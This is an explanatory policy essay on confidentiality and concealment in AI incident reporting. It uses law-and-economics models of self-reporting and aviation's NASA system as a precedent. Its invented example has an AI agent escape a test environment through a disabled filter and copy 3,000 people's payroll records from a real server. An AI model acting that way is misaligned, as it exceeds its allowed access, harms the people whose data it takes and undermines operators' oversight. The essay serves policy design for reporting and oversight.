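# Confidentiality and Concealment in AI Safety Incident Reporting

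## What an AI incident report says, who receives it and what it can expose

An AI incident report is an account of something that went wrong with an AI system. It may go to a government agency, another company, the victims or the general public. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had systems for such reports. The practice is newer for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, which people use for many different tasks, and governments and companies have yet to settle who must report what to whom. Confidentiality is a large part of the difficulty. Most people who know about a dangerous event work for the system's developer, and a promise of secrecy can persuade them to talk but can also keep everyone else from finding out what happened.

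### An invented incident

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) is testing a new agent (a model that carries out long computer tasks by itself). The agent's task is to repair faults in a practice copy of payroll software. At nine on Saturday evening, it leaves the test environment, reaches a real payroll firm's server, and copies the records of 3,000 people. A contractor finds this out from the logs at nine on Monday morning. A network filter should have stopped the agent, but an engineer had switched it off for an earlier test and forgotten to switch it back on. Nobody at the payroll firm has noticed.

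A full report would cover the agent's instructions and what it did instead, the 36 hours before anyone noticed, the filter and why it was off, and the payroll firm and the 3,000 people. It would also need evidence. In August 2026, a group of technology companies and open-source organisations drafted rules for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), whose members would tell one another about incidents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to preserve prompts, agent traces (the step-by-step record of what an agent did), tool calls (its commands to other software), identities, permissions and credentials. A model may behave differently the second time under much the same conditions, a problem that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists among those raised at a workshop of the National Institute of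 Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Such records therefore matter more for AI than for most software, because they may be the only evidence if nobody can rerun the event.

But in the invented case, a single log file contains people's salaries, the contractor's user name, the design of the developer's test and a usable way out of that test.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits that its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. An example is a test that someone stops for an unrelated reason a minute before the AI agent would have escaped the test environment.

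Other sources define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines them by their effects, as events that did harm or could have done so, and counts near misses as one kind of incident. The US government's definition is based on control. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices that define an "SI control incident" (SI is short for super intelligence). According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. If the agent had reached the payroll server but copied nothing, Wei and Heim would call it a near miss, while the agencies' definition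 could make it a full incident.

The word "uninstructed" also affects how the incident is classified. If an outsider had planted hidden text that steered the agent to the server, the agencies would treat the agent's actions as instructed and the outsider's attack as the main cause. NIST staff proposed a similar division in May in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), which separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Only the developer has the logs needed to tell which category the invented case belongs in.

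Near misses are worth collecting because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. Still, a developer that reports only harmful incidents would probably leave out most of what it could learn from.

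### Who reports, and under what name

The contractor is a source, the person who supplies the information. A source can also be an evaluator from outside the company, or a victim. Her report is confidential if the agency she writes to knows who she is but is not allowed to reveal it, and anonymous if the agency never learns who she is, for example because she posts a few printed pages with no return address. De-identification means removing details from a report that would reveal the person or organisation behind it, usually before sharing it further.

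In the longer version of their 2025 paper, Wei and Heim put anonymous and de-identified reports in a single category. It seems better to keep them separate. An agency that has a confidential report can call the contractor who wrote it to ask which filter she meant, and can still de-identify what it passes on. With an anonymous report, the agency has only the text, and Wei and Heim warn that such reports may be less reliable and may make follow-up impossible. They also note that the fear of discovery persists even in anonymous systems. That fear is understandable, because if only four people could open the logs she described, her manager could work out who wrote the report without seeing a name.

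Wei and Heim list anonymity as one of seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. They drew the list from a review of reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power and dams. The other choices are the purpose of the system, who sends and receives reports, whether it covers harms to safety, rights or security, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, and what happens after a report is made. Of the 30 academic and policy papers on AI that Wei and Heim coded, 21 did not discuss anonymity.

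A mandatory system needs a reporting threshold, which defines the events that the law requires people to report. Legislatures have set quite different thresholds. A voluntary system can accept any report, but it gets only what people choose to send. In both systems, one sender rarely knows everything about an incident. For example, the developer knows why its agent left the test, while the payroll firm knows what the 3,000 records contained. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft hitting birds and other animals, in which air traffic staff filed 7% of all reports in the government's database and added information to another 7% that came from other sources.

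What people report depends partly on who receives it. An agency with no power to punish may win trust more easily. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want reports at all if a large number would make it look bad. Ordinary users tend to complain to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that the 2025 version cites, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency.

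The recipient of a report can share it with trusted organisations, disclose it to the public or to victims, investigate, or impose a penalty. A source who does not know which of these will happen has good reason to hesitate before reporting.

### What secrecy protects

In the invented case, confidentiality could protect four different things, and different parties would gain or lose from protecting each one.

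The contractor benefits most from keeping her identity secret, because it protects her job and her prospects in a small industry. The public also benefits if she would otherwise have said nothing. According to Wei and Heim, fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason why individuals do not report. But her anonymity harms anyone she accuses wrongly, who cannot easily answer an unnamed critic, and it hinders investigators if even they do not know who she is.

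The payroll firm is the affected party, the outside organisation whose systems the incident touched. It may want its name kept out of the newspapers, because customers may leave and other intruders may try the same server. That is reasonable, but the 3,000 people in the records lose a great deal if the incident is also kept secret from them. The firm's privacy also benefits the developer, because journalists who don't know the firm's name can't call it to check the developer's version of events.

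A report may also reveal how the developer trains and tests its models, which competitors would like to know. It may be treated as an admission of fault in a later lawsuit, so the company may want its lawyers to run the inquiry under legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers, and work done for them, out of court. This secrecy mainly helps the developer. It hurts the payroll firm if the firm wants compensation, and it hurts any other company about to make the same mistake. There is still a case for some protection, because a company that expects everything it writes to be used in court will write less, and can easily decide that it is safer to say nothing.

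Lastly, the report describes the route that the agent took. This is a sensitive finding, meaning information that could help someone cause harm if it were published. Secrecy protects everyone who has the same weakness and has not yet repaired it, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the repair works. In ordinary computer security, this problem often goes away with time, because a company can describe the hole once it has fixed it. Wei and Heim doubt that this carries over to AI, where the fault may lie in the model's behaviour and a patch may not remove it. A finding could then stay dangerous for a long time, and secrecy that was meant to be temporary would last as long.

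These interests get mixed up, sometimes on purpose. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can cite the payroll firm's privacy or the danger of copycats, and both reasons may be true. It is therefore useful to ask whom each deletion protects.

### Four audiences

A company can also keep a report secret from some readers while sharing it with others. A report on the invented incident has four possible readers outside the company: a regulator, other developers, the payroll firm and the public. Officials and researchers already use different words for some of these exchanges. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority. The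 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that a developer may also brief a government voluntarily, for example about early results from its own testing. Wei and Heim add disclosure, in which one party informs many. They use the word for informing both victims and the public, though the payroll firm needs information that the public does not.

A report can be open to one of these readers and closed to another. This is one workable division for the invented case:

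| Part of the report | Regulator | Other developers | Payroll firm | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | In full | In full | Whatever it did on the firm's server | In outline |
| The 36-hour delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's route out | Yes | Yes, if they can keep it safe | Only the part that concerns its server | Not before the repair, perhaps never |
| Developer's name | Yes | Not for the technical lesson | Yes | Yes, if the public is to judge the company |
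| Payroll firm's name | Yes | No | (its own) | Only with good reason |
| Contractor's name | In confidence, or not at all | No | No | No |

The SAFE draft works similarly, with a different deadline for each audience. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a way for organisations to learn from security incidents confidentially. According to Axios, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send the exchange a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and follow with an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. If these periods start when the contractor reads the logs on Monday, customers would hear by Thursday morning and the exchange by Friday, while the public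 might wait a month. Members would have to report even if they believed the environment was only simulated. But "when appropriate" is vague, and the timetable Axios gives has no deadline for telling a regulator.

A report can also fail by reaching too few people. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, complain that a flaw that affects everyone is usually reported to only one company. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets anyone file a single report and sends it to everyone who needs it. When it was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had signed up to receive reports.

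### Learning and accountability

Reports have several uses, which require different facts. The people in the payroll records need a quick warning so that they can watch for fraud, but that warning doesn't have to explain why the filter was off. The developer's engineers need a detailed explanation of the cause to repair the system. Other developers need to know that leaving a filter off after one test can compromise the next one. Anyone trying to hold the developer to account needs to know which developer it was.

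Wei and Heim sort these uses under two goals. Learning means adapting after past incidents to prevent future harm. Accountability means imposing corrections or penalties for past harm, or deterring careless behaviour with the prospect of them. A system could pursue both goals, but Wei and Heim find that few do, because the goals call for conflicting designs. If a regulator invites companies to report voluntarily and then fines them for what they report, companies will stop reporting. One partial remedy is a safe harbor, which shields those who report from some or all penalties under stated conditions. Wei and Heim themselves suggest building a separate system for each goal.

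The difference is clearest with names. Readers can learn the same lesson about the filter from a report that names only "a developer", but nobody can fine a company without knowing which one it is. Accountability requires the company's name but usually not the contractor's, provided that the logs confirm her account. Wei and Heim therefore think anonymity can suit an accountability system when the source had no part in causing the incident.

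People can often learn from an incident without knowing which company reported it, but not always. Two anonymous reports of a forgotten filter might come from two companies with the same problem or from one company that never fixed it, and those call for different responses. Removing names is also likely to be weak protection, because there are so few frontier developers that a decent description of the model may identify the company. A legislature's needs lie somewhere in between. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want reports of harm partly so that officials can see where their existing powers fall short, and a pattern across many cases may be enough for that.

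The idea of running several reporting channels together is older than most of this work. In March 2024 Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. An independent board would investigate the serious cases, as boards already do in transport. Their main worry was gaps in the data. Healthcare had relied on voluntary reports and ended up with missing incidents and figures that nobody could compare. They found only two organisations that tried to collect AI incidents of every kind, both using media reports sent in by the public. The AI Incident Database held 547 incidents by September 2023, and the AIAAIC Repository had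 more than 1,100 entries by July of that year, though it also counts controversies. The payroll case would have entered such a database only if a journalist had heard of it.

Dixon and Frase's plan would require the developer to report the incident and would allow reports from the contractor and any of the 3,000 people who found out. When they wrote, the United States had no significant legislation in progress on incident reporting. By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, South Korea and California had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Dixon and Frase left it to a later paper to explain how anyone would share and use the data, including what each recipient must keep confidential.

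## When silence costs a company less than reporting

Suppose a law requires the developer in the payroll case to report what happened. On Monday morning the payroll firm still hasn't noticed, and only the contractor and a few colleagues know that the agent left its test. The managers can report it or say nothing. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple way to compare the two choices. Companies don't decide purely by arithmetic, but the comparison explains much of why some reporting rules fail.

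### The cost of reporting and the cost of silence

Call the cost of reporting R. It includes any penalty for the incident itself, the lawsuits that follow and the customers who leave. If the company says nothing and the incident never comes out, it pays nothing. If the incident does come out, the company pays R anyway, plus an extra penalty, C, for having hidden it. Call the probability of discovery p. On average, silence costs p(R + C), so a company that cares only about money will report when

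R ≤ p(R + C)

which is the same as saying that C must be at least R(1 − p)/p.

Many laws already penalize the failure to report. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the example of hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. Under the US law on hazardous substances, failing to report a release can lead to fines or imprisonment, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

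In a hypothetical version of the payroll case, reporting would cost the developer $50 million, and the incident has a 10% chance of coming out anyway. Without a concealment penalty, silence costs $5 million on average. The penalty, C, has to exceed $450 million to make reporting cheaper. If C is only $1 million, silence costs $5.1 million on average, and the company will report only incidents whose reporting cost, R, is below about $0.11 million, so the payroll incident stays hidden.

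The required penalty depends heavily on the chance of discovery:

| Chance that the incident comes out | Smallest C that makes reporting pay, if R is $50 million |
|---|---|
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 1% | $4,950 million |

The penalties at the bottom of the table are unrealistic because a company can't pay more than it owns. Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine in their model for this reason. If the developer is a start-up worth $100 million, even a penalty that takes everything makes silence cost only $10 million on average, so the start-up will hide any incident that would cost more than that to report. The threat of prison for managers could strengthen the deterrent. Kaplow and Shavell favor this threat because the state never has to carry it out against people who report.

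The other approach is to raise p. Doubling it from 10% to 20% lowers the required penalty from $450 million to $200 million, slightly more than halving R would. But somebody has to look for concealed incidents. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a paper by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues on designing incident reporting for AI, notes that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon invested $4 billion in a single developer, Anthropic. With resources that unequal, p will mostly depend on victims, journalists and employees.

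### Deciding whether to look

The example so far assumes that the developer already knows about the incident, but the developer also made an earlier choice about whether to search for incidents at all. The contractor happened to read the logs on Monday. Suppose there is also a year of older test logs that nobody has read, with a 20% chance of containing an incident as bad as the payroll one. Reading them would cost $0.5 million, and the resulting repairs would save the company $4 million on average, after allowing for the chance of finding nothing. If the logs do contain an incident and nobody reports it, there is still a 10% chance that it comes out.

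A company that never read its logs hasn't concealed anything, so under a duty to report only what it knows, it doesn't owe C. This gives the following average costs:

| What the developer does | If C is $1 million | If C is $450 million |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the logs unread | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Reads them and reports what it finds | $6.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Reads them and keeps quiet | A gain of $2.5 million | $6.5 million |

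The first row is 20% of 10% of $50 million. The second is $0.5 million for reading plus a 20% chance of paying $50 million, minus the $4 million saved by repairs. The third replaces the cost of reporting with the much smaller chance that the secret comes out.

With the small penalty, the developer reads the logs, fixes any faults and tells nobody, but with the large one it stops reading the logs. The faults then remain, and the developer knows less about its own agents than it did under the small penalty. Raising C to a billion dollars wouldn't help, because C doesn't appear in the first row.

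Polinsky and Shavell (2012) reach a similar result in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. They compare a rule that requires firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks with one that lets them choose. If the firms' knowledge is fixed, the mandatory rule is better, because consumers can use the information. But firms learn more about their products under the voluntary rule, since they can keep bad news to themselves, and this could make the voluntary rule better for society.

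In the working version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) say that the same holds when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect and firms don't mind revealing the risk. One explanation is that a customer who expects full compensation has no reason to pay less for a risky product, so the firm loses nothing by disclosing the risk.

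The argument gives only weak support for letting AI developers keep quiet, because it concerns customers who are deciding what to buy, and the 3,000 people in the payroll records never bought anything from the developer. They benefit from a discovery the company keeps to itself only through whatever repairs it chooses to make. Strict liability doesn't help them much either if there is a 90% chance that nobody traces the copied records back to the agent. But a duty to disclose can change how much there is to disclose, and that part of the result does seem to apply to AI developers.

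### Writing it down

Between finding an incident and reporting it, someone has to decide how much to put in writing. Suppose C is $1 million and the managers intend to stay silent. If the contractor only tells her manager what she saw, the chance of discovery is still 10%. If she writes a ten-page analysis, it might rise to 30%, because a court can order the company to hand the document over. That would raise the average cost of silence by about $10 million, from $5.1 million to $15.3 million. A company that intends to report has much less to fear from a written analysis, but lawyers for the payroll firm could still use it, so companies try to bring such work under legal privilege.

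Ordinary companies already face the risk that their own records will be used against them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that the US government can demand a company's records, and that neither the company nor its managers can refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination. One of their examples is the securities firm Princeton Newport. The government found signs in the firm's trading records that an employee had traded illegally, and later took evidence of alleged wrongdoing by the firm itself from its documents and from recordings of its traders' phone calls.

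AI agents automatically log much of what they do, but the company still decides how long to keep the logs and whether anyone writes an analysis of them. Once it deletes a log, there may be no other evidence of what the agent did.

### A duty to monitor

Punishing a company for everything that goes wrong can strengthen its incentive to stay silent. Arlen (1994) named this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman illustrate it with an example about employees who break the law.

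Suppose that five employees commit an offence if a firm doesn't monitor its staff, and the government detects each offence with a probability of 1/5. If the firm does monitor them, only three commit an offence, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2 because the government can obtain the findings. If the fine for each detected offence is F, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F in fines without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Monitoring therefore prevents two offences but raises the firm's expected fines by half. A larger fine doesn't change this, because both expected totals rise in proportion to F.

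Monitoring saves the firm money by preventing some offences and costs it money by exposing those that still happen, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Arlen and Kraakman also give a case where the savings are larger. Monitoring cuts the number of offences from five to two and raises the probability of detection to 1/3, so the expected fines fall from F, the fine for one offence, to two thirds of F. This gives the firm some reason to monitor, but not enough. Suppose each offence does harm h to other people and the fine is 3h, so that an offender's expected fine equals the harm. Preventing three offences then saves society 3h but the firm only h. Monitoring that costs 2h would benefit society, but the firm would refuse to pay for it.

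An employee may hold back from misconduct because she knows that someone is recording her calls. When the misbehaving party is an AI agent, most of the improvement probably has to come from people who read the logs and fix the problems they find. A developer that keeps logs but doesn't fix those problems gets the extra exposure without the benefit.

Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the firm monitored. In the simplest version, a firm that monitors properly isn't liable for its employees' offences. If the fine is twice the cost of monitoring, a firm in the first example expects to pay half as much if it monitors, so it does.

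The same approach works on the unread logs. Suppose the law requires the developer to keep and read them, and an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing if it doesn't. An $11 million fine for unread logs adds $5.5 million to the first row of the table, bringing it up to the $6.5 million that reading and reporting would cost. Any larger fine makes reading the better choice. The fine can be much smaller than $450 million because checking whether a company reads its logs is much easier than finding an incident it has hidden.

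But the duty to monitor doesn't replace the penalty for concealment. If C stays at $1 million, the developer will obey the monitoring rule and keep quiet about what it finds. The middle row is the cheapest only when both duties apply. Arlen and Kraakman favor a similar combination, in which penalties start high and fall for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even a firm that does all three would face a substantial penalty, so that it pays for the harm its business causes and has a reason to prevent that harm.

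The weakness of a duty to monitor is that somebody has to define adequate monitoring. If courts set the standard too low, firms will monitor too little, and if they set it too high, firms will waste money on monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman expect the most trouble where an industry has no standard technology, and where the precaution is human effort rather than equipment such as a tape recorder. AI monitoring has both problems. An inspector can easily tell whether the developer still has last year's logs, but it is much harder to tell whether the person who read them was paying attention. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly drafted duty will get firms to do some monitoring, while strict liability may get them to do none.

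A duty to monitor also works better if people know what to look for. Gailmard and colleagues warn that a reporting system is useful only if people can recognise a reportable event. They would begin by making reports mandatory for a few narrowly defined, severe events and leaving the rest voluntary.

### How confidentiality changes the numbers

Confidentiality is usually meant to lower R, the cost of reporting. If the developer can report the payroll incident to a regulator without customers or competitors finding out, R might fall from $50 million to $20 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the concealment penalty then needs to be $180 million instead of $450 million. A regulator that can't impose very large penalties therefore has a strong reason to offer confidentiality.

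But confidentiality can also lower p. If all incident reports are secret, a journalist who hears a rumour about payroll records can't check whether the developer has reported anything. The payroll firm can't look for a report that matches the odd traffic on its server, and outside researchers can't notice that one company reports far fewer incidents than similar companies do. Suppose this lowers the chance of discovery from 10% to 4%. The required penalty is then $20 million × 0.96/0.04, or $480 million. That is higher than the penalty required without confidentiality, even though reporting now costs much less.

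I have made up the drop to 4%, and nobody knows the real figure for AI.

 

Evidence from medicine suggests that outside access to reports can bring problems to light. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership founded in 1998 in which academic researchers investigated individual cases and analysed incident data on medicines. RADAR identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine surveillance had missed, and did so faster than the US drug regulator alone. A regulator can protect confidentiality without excluding outside researchers by giving them access under conditions or by publishing reports with the names removed.

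The effect on p also depends on whose identity is kept secret. Confidentiality for the developer tends to lower p, but confidentiality for the contractor raises it, because she is more likely to talk if her manager won't find out. A rule that protects "the reporter" without specifying whether that means the company or the person could raise or lower p.

### Immunity, and a cheaper alternative

A government could encourage reporting by promising not to punish anyone who reports, but the prospect of paying R also gives the company a reason to prevent incidents. Suppose the developer could spend $3 million on a second network filter that would cut the chance of a payroll-type incident next year from 20% to 10%. If an incident costs the company $50 million, the filter saves $5 million on average and is worth buying. If the company can report an incident and pay nothing, the filter saves nothing,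 and the company has no financial reason to buy it.

Kaplow and Shavell propose charging a company that reports an incident only what silence would have cost it on average. If the penalty on discovery is $500 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that reports pays $50 million. The company is no worse off for reporting, and it has as much reason to buy the filter as before, because an incident still costs it $50 million on average whether or not it reports. They suggest setting the charge equal to the expected penalty, or slightly below it to encourage reporting.

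The government gains because it doesn't have to investigate people who have already confessed. Imagine 1,000 companies, 100 of which have had an incident, and a regulator that inspects one company in ten. Without self-reporting, it inspects 100 companies and finds about ten incidents. With Kaplow and Shavell's charge, all 100 companies that had an incident report it, and the regulator inspects 90 of the remaining 900. It saves ten inspections and learns about 100 incidents instead of ten. Their paper is mostly about the saving, though they mention that early notice of a toxic spill can help limit the damage. For AI, learning about the other 90 incidents is probably worth more than saving ten inspections.

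The regulator still has to keep inspecting those 900 companies. If it stops because reporting is going well, p falls to zero and companies stop reporting.

The right discount also changes with time. Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses should get a larger reduction the less evidence the police already have. If the developer reports on Monday morning, when the chance of discovery is 10%, it should pay $50 million of the $500 million. If it waits until a journalist has called and the chance is 60%, it should pay $300 million. If an inspector who examines the right company overlooks the incident half the time, the expected penalty for silence on Monday falls to $25 million, and the charge for reporting has to fall to the same amount.

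Kaplow and Shavell also explain why some people would still stay silent. The discount may be too small, people may misjudge the risk or not realise what they have done, and some know that their own chance of discovery is unusually low. The last reason is a serious problem for AI. A regulator that sets its charge for an average company will choose $50 million. But a developer whose agent broke its limits on an internal server that no outsider uses may estimate its chance of discovery at 2%, which makes the expected cost of silence only $10 million. The regulator would then hear mostly about incidents that were fairly likely to be discovered anyway.

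Another difficulty is that a regulator controls only the fine. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer $30 million if the incident became known, whatever the regulator did, and the fine on discovery is $200 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence is 10% of $230 million, or $23 million. Reporting costs $30 million even if the regulator waives the whole fine. The fine on discovery would have to be at least $270 million for a complete waiver to make reporting cost no more than silence. With a smaller fine, the regulator would have to pay the developer to report, and Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm rewarded for reporting misconduct might encourage misconduct in order to report it.

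This supports a safe harbor that covers some lawsuits as well as fines, or confidentiality that reduces the number of lawsuits. Either would leave the payroll firm and the 3,000 people in its records less able to sue. Gailmard and colleagues favour protecting companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and openly and there was no wilful negligence or misconduct. Pilots in the United States who report incidents already get immunity from certain penalties. Gailmard and colleagues also suggest offering companies that report benefits such as technical help or combined data from the rest of the industry, which would lower R without taking anything from the victims. They caution, however, that voluntary systems with liability protections may still receive too few reports, and incomplete ones.

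### Reporting only what others can see

A company can also report an incident but leave out the worst details. Driverless cars are a useful example because the developer often can't hide the incident itself. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, requires developers of automated driving systems to submit accident data within one day.

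Suppose a driverless car hits a cyclist. Witnesses and police know about the crash, so the chance that it comes out is perhaps 95%. But only the company's own data show that the software detected the cyclist three seconds earlier and didn't respond, and the chance of that coming out might be 20%. If admitting either fact would cost the company $50 million, a concealment penalty of about $2.6 million would be enough to make it report the crash, but it would take $200 million to make it report the earlier detection. With any penalty between the two, the company would report the crash on time but leave out the detection, which is the most important fact.

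In the model, that omission is a calculation, but it could just as well be confusion. With a deadline of one day, the person who fills in the form may not have seen the data, or may not have understood it. An engineer may assume that a colleague has already told the regulator. The first report alone usually won't show which it was. Better evidence is who had seen the data by then, and how quickly the company corrected the report once the right people knew. A duty to update an early report helps in both cases, because it gives an honest company a chance to fix its mistake and forces a dishonest one to conceal the same information again, when it is harder to plead ignorance.

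A larger fine may deter a company from leaving something out on purpose, but it may not change a company that is merely disorganised, since nobody there decided to take the risk. The disorganised company probably needs a clearer form and one person responsible for filling it in. Trade secrecy makes both kinds of omission harder for outsiders to notice. Gailmard and colleagues list it among the reasons regulators know so much less about AI systems than the companies that build them do.

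### Leaks, reputation and managers

The model treats p as a fixed number and the company as a single person, and both assumptions can mislead.

A secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If 20 employees know about the payroll incident and each independently has a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one of them talks is about 18%. If 200 know, it is about 87%. A large developer may therefore be unable to hide an incident after investigating it thoroughly. This gives the developer a reason to report, but it also gives a nervous manager a reason to keep the investigation small. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers and safe harbors for outside evaluators to bring out information that developers don't disclose themselves. Both measures would raise p in the model.

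The risk of exposure also grows with each incident a company hides. If it hides ten incidents, each with a 10% chance of coming out, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and investigators who find one are likely to look for others. Frontier developers run tests constantly and will have many incidents over the years, so a policy of silence is riskier for them than hiding a single incident.

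Concern for its reputation can push a company towards either reporting or silence. Customers who discover that a company hid something may punish it more than any regulator would, and Arlen and Kraakman mention this as one reason a firm might report, particularly when its customers are the victims. In the model, this makes C larger than the legal penalty. A reputation for candour can also make later statements more believable, which helps a company that must convince governments that its models are safe. But the company that reports first may look worse than competitors that have had just as many incidents and said nothing. This makes R larger, at least until the others start to report too.

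A manager may prefer silence even when reporting is better for the company. Suppose C is $600 million. Silence then costs the company $65 million on average, compared with $50 million for reporting, so it should report. But the manager who switched off the filter might lose a $1 million bonus if the company reports, and $3 million in pay and prospects if the secret comes out later. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs her $0.3 million on average, so she will prefer it. She may also have moved to another company by the time anyone finds out, a possibility that Arlen and Kraakman raise about managers in general.

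A larger fine on the company won't change the manager's mind unless she bears some of it. Arlen and Kraakman cite a 1989 California law that makes managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations, and federal laws that pay people who supply information about insider trading or fraud against the government. In the payroll case, a law like California's would have to raise the manager's own loss on discovery from $3 million to more than $10 million to make reporting cheaper for her. A reward would instead give the contractor a reason to speak even if her manager had decided not to.

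## Aviation: confidential reports to NASA, and the proposal to copy them for AI

Pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence since 1976, usually without penalty. Researchers have been suggesting a similar system for AI for several years, and an industry alliance drafted one in August 2026. The draft leaves out several of the rules that the aviation system depends on.

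### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier. According to *Early Warning*, a study of confidential reporting systems, both crews misunderstood the same chart, but the first crew were flying in good weather and realised their error when they saw the mountain, while the TWA crew were in cloud. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* traces the confusion to an instruction from air traffic control, and adds that the first airline quickly warned its own crews but that other airlines never heard about it.

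The NTSB recommended a system for reporting incidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started one on 30 April 1975. But the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported a mistake were admitting it to an agency that might punish them. Less than four months later, the FAA agreed to hand the work to NASA. The current guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), says the FAA did this because NASA could keep everyone involved anonymous, which would bring in more information.

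NASA had no part in enforcement or accident investigation. According to NASA's own history, its researchers designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent, and the FAA agreed to pay for it. The system opened on 15 April 1976.

### What happens to a pilot's report

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes filing such a report in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay about AI incidents. He was flying in California when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter the airspace around a busy airport, but the controller had told him to stay out, and he briefly entered a corner of it. Nothing came of it, but the same overlap of radio calls could mislead another pilot in worse conditions.

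A pilot in his position fills in a form, on paper or online, that includes an identification strip with his name on it. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard. The analysts are retired controllers and mechanics and active or retired pilots, and they can telephone the sender if something is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and sends it back without keeping a copy. The staff also delete everything else that could identify the pilot or anyone named in the report. According to NASA slides (2021), they remove details that identify companies too.

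An ASRS report is therefore confidential until the analysts return the strip, and anonymous afterwards. They then have no name to give to the FAA or a court, and only the pilot has proof that he filed. The FAA says that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over.

If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert, with the names removed, to the FAA and others who can deal with it. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes the first three months, when NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts. It got replies to 108 of the alerts, and action was under way on 70.

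The narratives also go into a database that the public can search, and NASA discusses some of them in CALLBACK, a free monthly bulletin named after the analysts' phone calls. By 2006 it went to about 85,000 pilots, controllers and other aviation staff, according to Flying magazine. A system like this could have carried the first crew's warning to TWA in 1974, and the warning would have been just as useful without the name of the airline that sent it.

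### Why pilots bother

The FAA has promised pilots two things. Under section 91.25 of its regulations, it may not use a report to NASA, or anything derived from one, to take enforcement action against a pilot, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. Filing a report therefore can't start a case. But the FAA may hear about the same event from someone else, such as the controller who saw Accascina's aircraft on a radar screen. In that case the pilot can produce his stamped strip, and the FAA will impose no fine and will not suspend his licence if

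- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and revealed no lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found him in violation in an enforcement case in the previous five years; and
- he can prove that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still record that a pilot broke the rules, so a pilot who uses the waiver may not be able to use it again for five years. The waiver is a policy in a circular that has no force of law, while the ban on using reports is a regulation.

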